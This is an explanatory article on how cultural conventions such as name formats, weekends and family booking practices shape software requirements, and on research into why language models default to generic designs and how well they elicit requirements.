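# Cultural differences and generic defaults in software requirements and code written by language models

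## What culture has to do with software requirements and code

A software requirement is a statement of what a system must do or what quality it must have. Software teams collect requirements from the people who will use a system and then write code to meet them. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do part of this work. They draft requirements, interview users and write whole applications from a one-line request. Such a request leaves most of the program's details undecided, and some of those details differ between countries, communities and families. For example, people order their names differently, close their offices on different days and have different ideas about who may speak for an elderly parent.

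Suppose a clinic asks a model for "an appointment booking app". The request is *underspecified*, meaning that several different programs would satisfy it, but not all of them would suit the clinic. If the model does not ask for details, it has to make the choices that the request leaves open, and these choices are called *defaults*. The clinic might get boxes for first name, last name and mobile number, a Monday-to-Friday calendar, and a button for the patient to confirm the visit. A model may choose this design simply because similar forms are common in the code it learned from. The design would work well enough for many clinics.

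### What the clinic's request leaves open

Cultural differences are easiest to see in formats. Separate boxes for first and last names work for a patient called Maria Schmidt but not for an Indonesian patient who has only one name, and the labels are the wrong way round for anyone whose family name comes first. HexDocs' *Cultural naming conventions*, the guide to a software library for formatting names, collects similar cases, including a Māori king whose name is 85 characters long. Thai and Icelandic people expect a receptionist's patient list to be sorted by given name, according to guidance from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, quoted in CogDogBlog's *forming names* (2025). The date 04/05 means 4 May in London and April 5 in Chicago, and a Thai patient born in 1990 may give the year as 2533. A phone number field that accepts exactly ten digits rejects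 longer or shorter numbers.

Programmers use the term *locale* for a language and region together with their conventions for dates, numbers, sorting, names and the like. *Internationalization* means building software so that someone can adapt it to different locales without rewriting it. *Localization* means adapting it to a particular locale. Ready-made libraries provide much of what this requires. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for encoding the world's scripts, also publishes patterns for displaying people's names according to a locale's conventions.

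Local rules are harder. In Saudi Arabia the weekend is Friday and Saturday, while the United Arab Emirates moved its official weekend to Saturday and Sunday in 2022. A library can hold a table of weekends and public holidays if somebody keeps it up to date, but it can't give in advance the exact date of a festival that religious authorities set by sighting the moon the evening before. The law determines the tax on the consultation fee and the age at which a patient may consent without a parent. A model can often state the law correctly, but somebody has to tell it which country the clinic is in, and somebody answerable for the clinic ought to check. Spichkova and Schmidt point out in *Requirements Engineering for Global Systems* that one system for several countries can have a different set of requirements in each, because laws and cultural restrictions differ. They propose a formal method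 for analysing how the sets differ and depend on one another.

Requirements also depend on social practice, such as whether a daughter may book for her father and see what the visit is for, whether patients can choose whether a man or a woman examines them, and who reads a text message about a test result when a household shares one phone. The answers can vary between two clinics in the same town, and between two patients of the same clinic. Only people can supply them, and the receptionist probably knows most of them already. Adapting software to these practices can require deep changes to the program. W3C's *Localization vs. Internationalization* lists formats, sorting and legal requirements as matters for localization, and adds that localization "may even necessitate a comprehensive rethinking of logic" where local ways of doing business differ substantially from those of the originating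 culture.

### How a wrong requirement becomes a wrong data model

The established way to fill such gaps is *requirements elicitation*, which means using interviews, observation or other methods to learn from users and other stakeholders what a system must do. A *stakeholder* is anyone who uses, pays for, runs or is affected by the system. At the clinic, that includes the patients, the doctors, the receptionist and the owner, as well as the daughter who makes the calls. Teams often write down what they learn as *user stories*, short requirements in the form "As a [role], I want [function], so that [reason]". A model might begin the clinic's list with "As a patient, I want to book an appointment online, so that I do not have to phone."

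That sentence treats the patient and the person who books as one person, and whoever builds from it will probably do the same in the data model, which defines what the database stores and how the items relate. Suppose the database has a table of patients, in which each mobile number may occur only once, and a table of appointments, each linked to one patient. The father has no phone, so his daughter registers with her own number and books his visit. The database now holds an appointment for her, and the doctor enters his blood pressure in her record. When her mother falls ill, the daughter uses the same account again because the number is already taken.

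A wrong label is a much smaller problem. If the form has "Zip code" where local people write "Postcode", someone edits one line of text and the stored records remain valid. To repair the patient table, a programmer has to separate the person who logs in from the person who is ill, add a record of who may act for whom, and rewrite every screen, reminder and report that relied on the old arrangement. The app never recorded which of the old appointments were the daughter's own, so the clinic still has to ask.

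Software can mishandle names in the same way. If the last name is compulsory, a patient with only one name may type it twice or enter a full stop, and no later program can reliably distinguish a repeated name from two names that really are the same. W3C warns that people who build web forms and databases often assume too much because they do not know how different names can be in other countries. The Unicode patterns do not solve this problem, since they only arrange the name fields that a database already holds. Specialists also took some time to settle on better advice. Martin Dürst recalled on a W3C mailing list that W3C's internationalization experts had once told other groups to replace "first name" and "last name" with "given name" and "family name". He thought this "not good enough", and believed that the later advice was to offer free-form fields, perhaps different ones for different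 uses.

### What practitioners report about culture and elicitation

Researchers studied culture and requirements well before language models wrote any. Their work touches on two questions that need separate answers. The first is how culture affects the way stakeholders talk during elicitation, including who speaks, who contradicts whom and what people leave unsaid. For example, a clinic's receptionist may keep quiet because the director is in the room. The second is how culture affects what the software must do. If daughters book appointments for their fathers, the clinic's app must support that, regardless of who attends the elicitation meeting.

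Most of the studies concern the conversation, and many come from one group at RMIT University in Melbourne. Alsanoosy, Spichkova and Harland (2018), in *Cultural Influences on Requirements Engineering Process in the Context of Saudi Arabia*, interviewed six software practitioners and two university researchers. They found them by snowball sampling, in which each participant suggests others. The interviews covered 30 questions, took about 90 minutes each, and ran in Arabic or English as the participant preferred. From the transcripts the researchers drew ten cultural influences:

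- deference to elderly people and to high authorities
- autocratic decision-making
- limited trust
- belief in expertise
- relationships
- empathy with the client
- letting the strongest win
- gender segregation
- dress code
- the use of English for requirements documents

Several of these affect whose needs get into the document. The interviewees thought it important to learn top managers' vision before going to the end users, and they mostly settled conflicts between the two in the managers' favour. Five described deference to customers as standard practice. One participant told Alsanoosy and colleagues that once the decision-maker is satisfied, "we do not care about the end users' needs". Another said officials supplied the requirements for government software in a session that no end user attended. If the clinic's booking app were handled this way, only the director would describe what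 it needs, so the developers would not hear about the shared phones.

Five participants said that communicating with Saudi women during the process was no problem, which an outsider might not expect, and only one found it difficult. The five met the women at their workplaces or used Skype or email. The use of English may matter more. All participants said that teams usually write software documents in English, although Arabic is the country's official written language, so some clients have to approve requirements in a language they read poorly.

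Eight people is a very small sample, and none of them took part as a client or an ordinary user. Alsanoosy and colleagues recognize this problem in at least one of their findings. The practitioners believed that Saudi customers accept expert advice because it is valuable, but the practitioners are the experts, so they were judging their own advice.

Alsanoosy, Spichkova and Harland later studied practitioners in their own city, Melbourne. For *Cultural Influence on Requirements Engineering Activities* (2019), they interviewed 16 people from 16 organisations and questioned 13 of them again about three months later. They identified 13 cultural characteristics. Five interviewees described hidden agendas, such as managers who push a requirement to get something else that they will not mention. In the second round, seven people judged hidden agendas harmful, and two thought they could help if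 the manager had a good idea of the outcome needed. Eight described clients who resist change. Six complained of requirements that prescribe a solution instead of stating a need. One could make the same complaint about the clinic, which asked for an app before anyone had established what its patients found hard about booking.

Some of this may not be *national* culture. Office politics and stubborn clients exist in most places, and a study of one country has no comparison group to show whether a habit is particular to Melbourne or general.

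Reviews of the literature provide less evidence than their totals suggest. The RMIT group's first review, of research up to 2018, listed 16 cultural influences. For the follow-up, *Cultural influence on RE activities* (RE stands for requirements engineering), Muzammel, Spichkova and Harland (2024) screened 2,512 papers from 2019 to 2023 and kept 19, which report 17 studies. They counted 33 influences, 17 of them already in the first review and 16 new. But nine of the 19 papers are by Alsanoosy, Spichkova and Harland, and one of those nine is the first review itself. Three influences that count as confirmed (hierarchical structure, protecting workmates' jobs, and saving face) have no other source in the list. Siakas, Georgiadou and colleagues (2024), who are outside the group, also note in *Overcoming Obstacles in Global Requirements Elicitation* that little earlier work deals specifically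 with culture in multicultural elicitation. They propose a framework, but so far its only support is the judgement of experts from industry and universities.

All of these studies also looked at people eliciting requirements from other people. The interviews don't show whether a receptionist who would never contradict a director would tell a chatbot the truth or repeat the director's version.

### National averages and individual users

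The RMIT group sorts its findings by the dimensions of Geert Hofstede, who compared national cultures by surveying employees of IBM between 1967 and 1973. The current model gives each country a score from 0 to 100 on six dimensions:

- *power distance*, how far people accept that power is unequal
- *individualism*, as against loyalty to the group
- *masculinity*, roughly competition as against cooperation
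- *uncertainty avoidance*, discomfort with unclear situations
- *long-term orientation*, how a society weighs its past against present and future challenges
- *indulgence*, how freely people may enjoy life

In the figures that Alsanoosy and colleagues used in 2018, Saudi Arabia scores 95 for power distance and the United States 40.

If such scores predicted how elicitation goes, a team could look up a country before its first meeting. *A Framework for Identifying Cultural Influences on Requirements Engineering Activities* (2020) presents the group's tool for this purpose, which maps Hofstede's scores to the influences a practitioner may encounter. In *Cultural Impact on Requirements Engineering Activities* (2025), Muzammel, Spichkova and Harland tested the framework by interviewing 20 Bangladeshi practitioners in Bengali and comparing the 18 influences they found with the framework's list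 for Bangladesh. The table lists the influences that at least seven practitioners mentioned.

| Influence | Mentioned by (of 20) | Harmful | Helpful | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised decision-making | 17 | 15 | 2 | yes |
| Communication context | 17 | 17 | 0 | no |
| Managers' influence | 11 | 11 | 0 | yes |
| Clients' resistance | 11 | 11 | 0 | yes |
| Building relationships | 10 | 0 | 10 | yes |
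| Coordination and teamwork | 9 | 9 | 0 | no |
| Aiming for quick results | 7 | 7 | 0 | yes |

The framework predicted 11 of the 18 influences, or 61%. All of its predictions turned up, though only one participant mentioned avoiding conflicts. The seven influences it missed included communication context, broadly how much people say outright and how much they expect others to infer. This tied for the most frequent answer and is a serious omission for anyone eliciting requirements. Managers' influence and clients' resistance were also among the complaints in Melbourne, so predicting them for Bangladesh is not much of an achievement.

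The main objection to Hofstede's scores is that a country's average does not describe a person. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture*, combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. They suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions or social classes. Hofstede himself reported that country of residence accounted for only 4.2% of the variance in his survey answers. *What national culture dimension scores for individuals tell us about people*, a conference talk of May 2025, reports scores for 44,000 people in 54 countries on two dimensions of a revised model, and the scores of people from different countries overlap widely. The talk still gives national culture a role, as a "codebook" that everyone in a country shares. The Culture Factor, the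 company that publishes the current scores, similarly says in its *Frequently asked questions* that not everyone reflects the country's culture, but everyone has grown up within it.

The averages are also disputed. Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues (2025), in *Individualism–Collectivism*, found that Hofstede's scores substantially overstate individualism in English-speaking countries and collectivism in East Asia. The Culture Factor revised the scores of several Arab countries in 2022 and the scores for individualism and long-term orientation in 2023, so a model or consultant using an older table may have the wrong numbers.

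A power-distance score of 95 is not enough to tell whether a particular patient at the clinic wants a son to manage the appointments. A model that built the app assuming that patients do would be *stereotyping*, which means adapting to what a group is assumed to want when the individual user may want something else. The model does not need the score if the app lets each patient name a helper or choose not to have one.

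### Culture and what the software must do

There is less research on the product than on the conversation. *Two Integration Pathways in Human-Centered Requirements Engineering* (2026), a survey of the wider field, states that regional, linguistic and societal influences often shape user requirements, and cites one study for it. The example closest to the clinic is a mobile health app whose interface Alsswey and Al-Samarraie designed around the cultural preferences of Arab users. Muzammel and colleagues report that users were highly satisfied with it in usability tests, but mention no comparison with an ordinary interface, so it is hard to know how much of the satisfaction came from the adaptation. Alsswey and Al-Samarraie based their design guidelines on Hofstede's dimensions, so the app fits an average Arab user, and a clinic would still have to find out how closely its own patients match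 that average.

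## Why language models tend towards one generic design

If a clinic in Jakarta and a clinic in Chicago ask a model for the same appointment booking app, both may get a form with separate boxes for first and last name. The usual explanation has five steps. Researchers have tested some of these steps, but rarely on the parts of software where culture matters.

| Step | Have researchers tested it on software? | Have they tested it elsewhere? |
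|---|---|---|
| 1. Requests leave choices open | They have observed it in developers' prompts | Not needed |
| 2. Public code and documentation are mostly in English and carry their authors' conventions into the model | No | Indirectly, in chat answers |
| 3. The model turns a majority among its training examples into a near-uniform output | Yes, for libraries and programming languages | Yes, for one-word answers |
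| 4. Later training strengthens the default | No | Yes, but they disagree about the stage |
| 5. Coding products reward finishing without questions | No, there are only examples | No |

### From the request to the training data

Even programmers leave much out of their requests. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) note in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* that developers often don't say which library (ready-made code that a program builds on) they want, and that many end users cannot judge the model's choice. A clinic owner is even less likely to say how the database should store names, because they have probably never thought of it as a choice.

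The model fills the gap from what it learned in training, which includes public code, documentation and developer forums. Most of this material is in English, and the people who wrote it mostly did so for users they knew. Gröpler, Klepke and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Generative AI in Software Engineering*, argue that assumptions about gender or race in existing programs can pass into generated code, along with preferences for particular vendors and libraries. It is a vision paper from a European group of companies and universities, and it does not test these claims. Testing them would be difficult because AI companies rarely disclose the code they train on, so outsiders cannot count, for example, how many of the registration forms in it require a last name.

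### What happens to a 70% majority

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Suppose that 70% of the training examples comparable to the clinic's request store a name as first name and last name, and 30% use a single full-name field. As a simplification, if the name format is a single choice and the model has learned the proportions exactly, it gives the two formats probabilities of 70% and 30%. If the software around the model always takes the most likely continuation, every clinic gets first name and last name, and the single field never appears in the output.

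Most products draw a continuation at random instead, which is called *sampling*. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours likely continuations. It raises each probability to the power *k*, where *k* is 1 divided by the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

share of the majority format = 0.7^k / (0.7^k + 0.3^k)

At temperature 1, the majority format keeps its 70% share. Its share rises to 84% at temperature 0.5 and 99% at 0.2. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely continuation.

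So sampling brings back some variety, but not specifically for the clinics that need it. At temperature 1, about three clinics in ten get the full-name field at random, so the clinic in Jakarta is no more likely to get it than the one in Chicago. Each clinic also sees only one result, so neither learns that another draw could have produced a different form.

The example depends heavily on the word "comparable", because if a request mentions Jakarta or is in Indonesian, other training examples become relevant and the majority may change. The argument is strongest for requests without such cultural cues.

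### Tests on words, libraries and programs

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to name a tree and to answer 95 similar one-word questions, up to eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the tree answers, while 31% of American students in an older survey gave it as their first answer. Across the 20 categories that could be compared this way, the top answer averaged 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. The procedures differed somewhat, since the students listed as many examples as they could.

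The top answer was often not the most common word. "Potato" is more frequent in text than "carrot", yet when asked for a vegetable, models answered "carrot" 92% of the time and "potato" only 4 times out of 828. Parikh calculated that if models drew their answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would take 12% on average, but it took 63%. A simple count of training text may therefore not be enough to predict a default. This doesn't refute the 70% example, which concerns comparable examples rather than words in general, and "carrot" may well be the more common answer in texts where someone is asked to name a vegetable.

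Temperature is also a less reliable control than the formula suggests. When Parikh repeated the test at temperature 0, variety didn't drop for 47 of the 105 model services, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. Letting models reason before they answered didn't add variety, and 22 of 25 models whose reasoning can be switched off gave more conventional answers with it on.

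In the closest test on software, Twist and colleagues asked eight models, 100 times each, to write the first code for a database project. All eight used the same Python library, SQLAlchemy, in 99% or 100% of their responses. The researchers also described five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must react very quickly. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. When the researchers asked the models which language would suit each project best, the top recommendation matched the language the model mostly used in only 7 of the 40 cases. If the same gap between what models recommend and what they write exists for cultural conventions, a model could explain Indonesian names correctly in a chat and still write a form that requires a last name.

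Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones still have strong defaults. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports how Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, handled requests that named no tool. The model picked Stripe all 21 times it chose a payment service, and GitHub Actions all 55 times it chose a tool for automated testing and release. Amplifying sells such measurements to tool vendors, so it has an interest in showing that defaults matter. The payment result is the most relevant to culture, because a payment service has to operate where the clinic is and accept the payment methods its patients use.

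Other defaults vary more between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, a temporary store for frequently used data, whereas Fable 5 did so in 57% of its picks. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, also for Amplifying, found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents had the same top choice in 7 of 12 categories. The generic design that a clinic gets therefore depends partly on which product it uses and when. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) also found that C++ programs for one task had an average similarity of 0.76 when they came from the same model and 0.55 when they came from different models. Using the same prompting strategy raised similarity by only 0.02 to 0.03.

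There is also evidence against a general trend towards sameness. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 code changes that agents proposed to software projects, and found a surprisingly diverse set of libraries. In an existing project, developers have made many of the choices before the agent starts, which may explain much of the difference from the earlier tests. A clinic that starts from nothing has no earlier choices for the agent to follow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) studied entries to contests on Kaggle, a data-science site. It found that the code had become more alike in its wording, but found no evidence that contestants' approaches had converged.

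These measures are weak evidence for or against cultural defaults. Two booking apps can use different libraries and share almost no code, yet both reject a patient who has only one name.

### What later training adds

Companies train language models in stages. *Pretraining* on a very large body of text produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the company trains the base model on example requests with good answers. The company then usually trains the model on people's ratings of competing answers, and on tasks that a computer can check, such as code that must pass tests. *Post-training* means all the training after pretraining.

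Ratings can strengthen a default even when the raters have no view about culture. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers in which both answers to a prompt had the same score for correctness. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with typicality measured by the probability that a base model gives to the text. Zhang and colleagues then derived what happens when a company trains on such ratings. Among equally useful answers, the new probability is proportional to the old one raised to the power γ, where

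γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is the weight that raters give to typicality, and β is the strength with which training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. The formula has the same form as the temperature formula, with γ in place of *k*. A γ of 2 turns the 70% majority into 84%, and a γ of 5 turns it into 99%, even with the temperature unchanged.

The derivation applies to answers that raters consider equally useful, and a rater's culture could affect which answers those are. A rater who has a first name and a last name will find nothing wrong with either form and may prefer the familiar one. This is an inference from the formula, because the ratings were of general chat answers, not registration forms.

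Researchers disagree about which training stage reduces variety the most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises work by Liu, who found that supervised fine-tuning preserves variety and that training on preferences reduces it. Parikh found the largest change during supervised fine-tuning. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish a copy of the model after each stage, the share of answers that matched the most common answer across all models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after supervised fine-tuning. It hardly changed in the later stages (58% and then 57%).

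Fine-tuning may only bring out preferences that the base model already had. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a small base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about a thousand examples, including 30 that showed how to answer a request for a metaphor. None of the 30 was about time, but the model still favoured one metaphor for it, a river. They then added one example that called time a sandwich. The model still used the river in 48% of its answers and did not adopt the sandwich, which it did only when the training data contained five to seven copies of that example. If registration forms behave like metaphors, which is far from certain, adding one or two Indonesian forms to the fine-tuning data would change very little.

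Training models on code tests may also push them towards a generic design. If every patient in the tests has a first and a last name, the model is rewarded for producing the usual form, but not for handling a patient with only one name. This argument is plausible, but the studies of training stages used trees and metaphors rather than code.

### Countries and values in chat answers

Two studies from 2026 measured something closer to culture. Neither tests software: both analyse chat answers.

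For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (2026), Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados wrote 1,320 questions on topics such as food, family life and politics. Each question left the place unspecified and told the model to choose one. They asked eight models the questions in 24 languages and had another model record which countries the answers mentioned.

The language of the question largely determined which countries the models referred to. Depending on the model, between 43% and 78% of the references were to countries where that language is official. Among the other countries, Japan was the most common for five models, the United States was for two, and they tied for one. Questions in English drew 2,893 references to Japan across 10,560 answers.

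For the clinic in Jakarta, the language effect probably matters more than the result about Japan. In Indonesian, 76% of the references were to countries where the language is official. If code works the same way, a request in Indonesian contains a useful cue that the same request in English lacks. Language would still be a crude guide, because in this study an answer about Mexico counts as a match for a question in Spanish, even though it would not help a clinic in Peru.

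The lean towards Japan also shows that a default need not be American. Similarly, in Parikh's study, the models gave the United States in two of 820 answers when asked to name a country, though 66% of the American students had named it. But the instruction "choose yourself the place" encourages an interesting example in a way that a request for a booking app does not, so the lean towards Japan is no reason to expect Japanese address formats in the clinic's app.

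Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also compared base models with their finished versions, in English only. In seven of eight pairs, the finished model spread its references less evenly across countries. In the OLMo models, most of this shift occurred during supervised fine-tuning. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that the regional bias arises mainly in post-training, whereas Fortier and colleagues would say that post-training reveals a preference that was already there. Either account could explain why the concentration becomes visible at fine-tuning.

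The second study, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. The dilemmas included an arranged marriage, a career abroad with ageing parents at home, and a disagreement with a doctor. Two other models scored the 840 responses from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the study compared these scores with answers from the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figure for the user's country. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, while the advice for Japan was 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey figure. Advice on whether to challenge a manager was slightly more deferential than expected from the surveys.

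The size of the gap may be unreliable. The survey figures put Nigeria at exactly 1.00 on attitudes to divorce and Japan at exactly 5.00. The paper says these are the ends of the survey's own answer scale, but that would mean every respondent in each country chose the same extreme answer. It seems more likely that the scale runs from the lowest-scoring country to the highest, in which case subtracting the survey figure from the advice score doesn't give a meaningful distance. The evidence that the advice favours personal autonomy doesn't depend on the surveys. One of the scoring models rated the advice's support for autonomy at around 4.5 out of 5.

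Jeripity Venkata suggests English-language training text, raters from individualist societies and feedback from users as causes, but tests none of them. A similar lean towards the individual in software might produce a clinic app in which only the patient can book, see or cancel a visit. This is a guess, because a model that advises users to put personal wishes first can still build a family account when asked for one.

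### Finishing without asking

The tendency towards a generic design would matter less if models asked about local needs, such as how a clinic's patients write their names. Coding agents write, run and correct code over many steps, with varying amounts of supervision. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of agents that run commands on live systems, reports that some ask a person to confirm every action and others run unsupervised. In an unsupervised run, a question stops the work until somebody answers it. Benchmarks that count only working code also don't reward agents for asking. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents ask about unclear instructions, recommends evaluating code on more than correctness.

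In one of Amplifying's examples, Claude Fable 5 was building a login system and considered Supabase, a hosted database and login service. Supabase requires an account that only a human can create, so the agent wrote a simpler login itself, explained why in its summary, and arranged the code so that the user could switch to Supabase later. This was sensible for a prototype, but it is a single example and doesn't show that commercial pressure caused the behaviour. The tests of remedies examine whether asking questions leads to better-fitting software.

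### When one default for everyone is right

Some defaults should be the same everywhere. Unicode lets one database hold names in Thai, Arabic and Latin letters. The international date standard ISO 8601 puts the year first, then the month and the day, so 2026-05-04 means 4 May in both London and Chicago. An app can store dates that way and display them in the order and calendar that patients expect. Choosing a different storage format for each clinic for the sake of diversity would only create errors.

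Common choices also save money. Twist and colleagues criticise the models' habits but acknowledge that well-known, actively maintained libraries often make code more reliable, easier to read and more compatible with other systems. A clinic whose app breaks can more easily find a programmer who knows SQLAlchemy than one who knows an obscure alternative. A small clinic could also hardly afford to test and update a separate version of its app for each community.

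A generic form also avoids stereotyping. If a model responds to an Arabic name by setting the app to offer women only female doctors, it imposes a practice that the patients may not follow. A generic form can instead let every patient state a preference.

Most of these advantages come from a default that works for everyone, and the most common default doesn't always work for everyone. The single full-name field is the minority format in the 70% example, yet it accepts both Maria Schmidt and a patient with one name. An insurer may demand the family name separately, in which case the clinic could add an optional second field.

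A default that suits only some users can be harmless if it is easy to see and change. A clinic that opens on Sundays will notice a Monday-to-Friday calendar on the first day and can correct it on a settings screen. The rule against sharing a mobile number is more dangerous, because the app works when the owner tries it with one phone and one patient. By the time a family runs into the rule, the clinic may have months of records. *CONTRA* (2026), which develops a method for choosing an agent's questions, describes how an unnoticed assumption becomes harder to correct as development builds on it. One sentence in the model's reply, stating that every patient needs a separate phone number, would let the clinic object before anyone registers.

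## How well language models elicit requirements in general tests

When a request leaves gaps, a model can ask about them or draft requirements for the clinic to correct, instead of filling the gaps with defaults. Researchers have tested how well models do both, mostly on requests for ordinary business software. They did not design these tests to measure culture, so a good result is weak evidence that a model gets local needs right, unless the scoring could have detected a mistake about them.

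### What a high score can hide

Many of the tests compare a model's requirements with a reference list. *Recall* is the share of the list that the model produced. *Precision* is the share of the model's requirements that are on the list.

Suppose the reference list for the clinic's app has 20 requirements. Eighteen would suit almost any clinic, such as cancelling a visit or sending a reminder. The other two are local: relatives must be able to book for a patient, and a patient with only one name must be able to register. A generic draft that includes those 18 but neither local requirement still has a recall of 90%.

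Now suppose that whoever wrote the list also missed the two local requirements. The list then has 18 entries, and the same draft scores 100%. A better draft, with all 20 requirements, scores lower. Its recall is also 100%, but its precision is only 90% because the two local requirements count as errors.

Neither recall nor precision shows whether an added requirement is harmful. If a draft adds the rule that each mobile number may belong to only one patient, its recall doesn't change, and its precision falls no more than it would for a harmless addition.

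### Drafts written from a short description

In one test, people preferred a model's requirements to a professional's, but neither could ask questions. Hymel and Johnson (2025), in *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering*, collected written software ideas from 50 people recruited through LinkedIn and the freelancing site Upwork. GPT-4 turned each idea into a list of user stories from a single prompt. A freelancer did the same in one hour without AI tools. The researchers told freelancers who had questions to make their best guess.

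The people who submitted the ideas then rated both documents from 1 to 10 for how well they matched the idea, without knowing who wrote which. The model's documents scored about 8.5 on average, 1.12 points higher than the freelancers'. Each of the model's documents cost about six cents, compared with $100 for a freelancer's.

Hymel and Johnson also report a trend towards 10.2% greater completeness. This figure is the difference in how many people called each document "fairly complete", the middle of three answers. It doesn't mean that the model found 10.2% more requirements, and the overall difference in completeness ratings could easily be due to chance (p = 0.877).

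Some details of the test may have favoured the model. Its prompt required at least 40 user stories, while the freelancers had to supply at least 20 features, and its documents averaged five more stories. The model's document was also always labelled "Document 01", so people may have read it first. Both researchers work for Crowdbotics, the software development company that sponsored the study.

The judges were the people who wanted the software, so a culturally wrong requirement could have lowered their ratings. But one bad user story among nearly 40 may hardly affect an overall score, and a clinic owner may not notice a rule that only causes trouble for families who share a phone. Scores for the freelancers' documents varied much more than scores for the model's, with standard deviations of 2.3 and 1.3 points. This could be because the model always writes a safe, generic draft, or because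 the freelancers differed in skill.

Models did worse when researchers compared their drafts with experts' requirements for healthcare. *Context-aware LLMs for healthcare requirements engineering* describes a simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers tested each model with three kinds of background material (none, material from a proposal, or research literature) and three roles (none, paediatrician, or geneticist). They ran each of the 27 combinations of model, material and role 50 times, for 1,350 outputs.

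The match with the experts' requirements was consistently low. Retrieved background material shortened the lists without bringing them closer to the experts', and the assigned roles had little effect. Repeated runs gave similar results, so asking the same model again probably wouldn't have found what was missing. Telling a model to act as a local expert may also do little to bring out local requirements, although the roles in this test were medical specialities, not places. The experts' list could have gaps too, since a need known only to patients' families might have been absent from both lists.

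### Models as interviewers

To find out whether a model would ask about shared phones, researchers have to let it hold a conversation. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) had GPT-4o interview people by text chat in 33 sessions. The participants, mostly computer science students, read a role description and then played a client who wanted software for either a hair and nail salon or three ski resorts. The interviews were supposed to be in English, but the participants were all native German speakers and some switched to German, which the model handled without trouble.

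The researchers wrote the reference lists themselves from the role descriptions, with 8 requirements for the salon and 12 for the ski resorts. With a three-sentence prompt, the model fully elicited 61% of the requirements and partly elicited another 13%. The study's main result, 73.7%, combines the two. A longer prompt with detailed interviewing guidelines did no better on this measure. The model made about as many interviewing mistakes as students with some training had made in an earlier study.

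A student playing a salon owner has no real customers to draw on. If real customers wanted hours reserved for women, this could come up in the interview only if the role description mentioned it, and it would count toward the recall score only if the researchers had included it in their list of requirements.

One exchange also shows how a default can enter an interview. A participant couldn't say how a customer would make a booking and asked the model for help. The model described a process in which the customer starts on a home page and then chooses a service. Korn and colleagues note that the model's suggestions occasionally influenced the direction of the conversation. When a client accepts such a suggestion, the model's default is recorded as the client's requirement.

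Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, studied single questions instead of whole interviews. Trained interviewers asked people how they find apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. GPT-4o then received parts of the conversations and wrote its own follow-up questions. Raters found them no worse than the interviewers' questions for relevance, clarity and how informative the answer was likely to be. When the prompt named a common interviewing mistake to avoid, the model's questions did better than human ones.

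Shen and colleagues mention cultural differences as one reason why elicitation results vary, but their test could hardly detect such differences because all interviewees had to be fluent in English and the raters did not judge tact. The question "Who else reads your text messages?" is clear and relevant, but a patient may not want to answer it.

### Models on both sides of the interview

In *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?*, Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues (2025) used models as both interviewer and customer. They repeated an experiment in which 30 students had each interviewed a researcher playing the customer for a summer camp's management system. The researcher answered from 53 user stories, which also served as the reference list. In the new version, 30 copies of a model conducted the interviews, and another copy of the same model played the customer, given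 the same 53 stories. They tested ten models, all from 2024 or earlier.

Two stories counted as a match if software that compares the meaning of texts gave them a similarity of at least 0.8. Depending on the model, the models' stories covered between 58% and 96% of the reference list, and the students' stories covered 53%. At a threshold of 0.85, the best model covered 89% and the students 15%. The figures appear to pool all 30 interviews from each source, so a single interview would have covered less.

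Part of the gap may come from wording. A model with access to the reference stories can repeat their phrases in its answers, and the interviewing model can copy them into its own stories. The students instead listened to a person and wrote up their notes. The students' steep drop at the stricter threshold fits this explanation.

The matching is also too rough to detect many local differences. When people checked a sample of pairs with a similarity of 0.8 or more, they judged only 72.5% to have the same meaning. A story in which a patient books a visit might therefore count as the same requirement as one in which a daughter books it for her father.

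On average, 98.6% of the stories in one student's list had no match in another student's, compared with 44% to 75% for two copies of the same model. This measure also counts different wording as diversity, so it probably overstates how much the students disagreed about content. Quattrocchi and colleagues warn that the reference list covers mainly standard needs, and that high coverage may reflect a preference for the familiar. An unusual but important requirement from a student would not have raised the coverage score.

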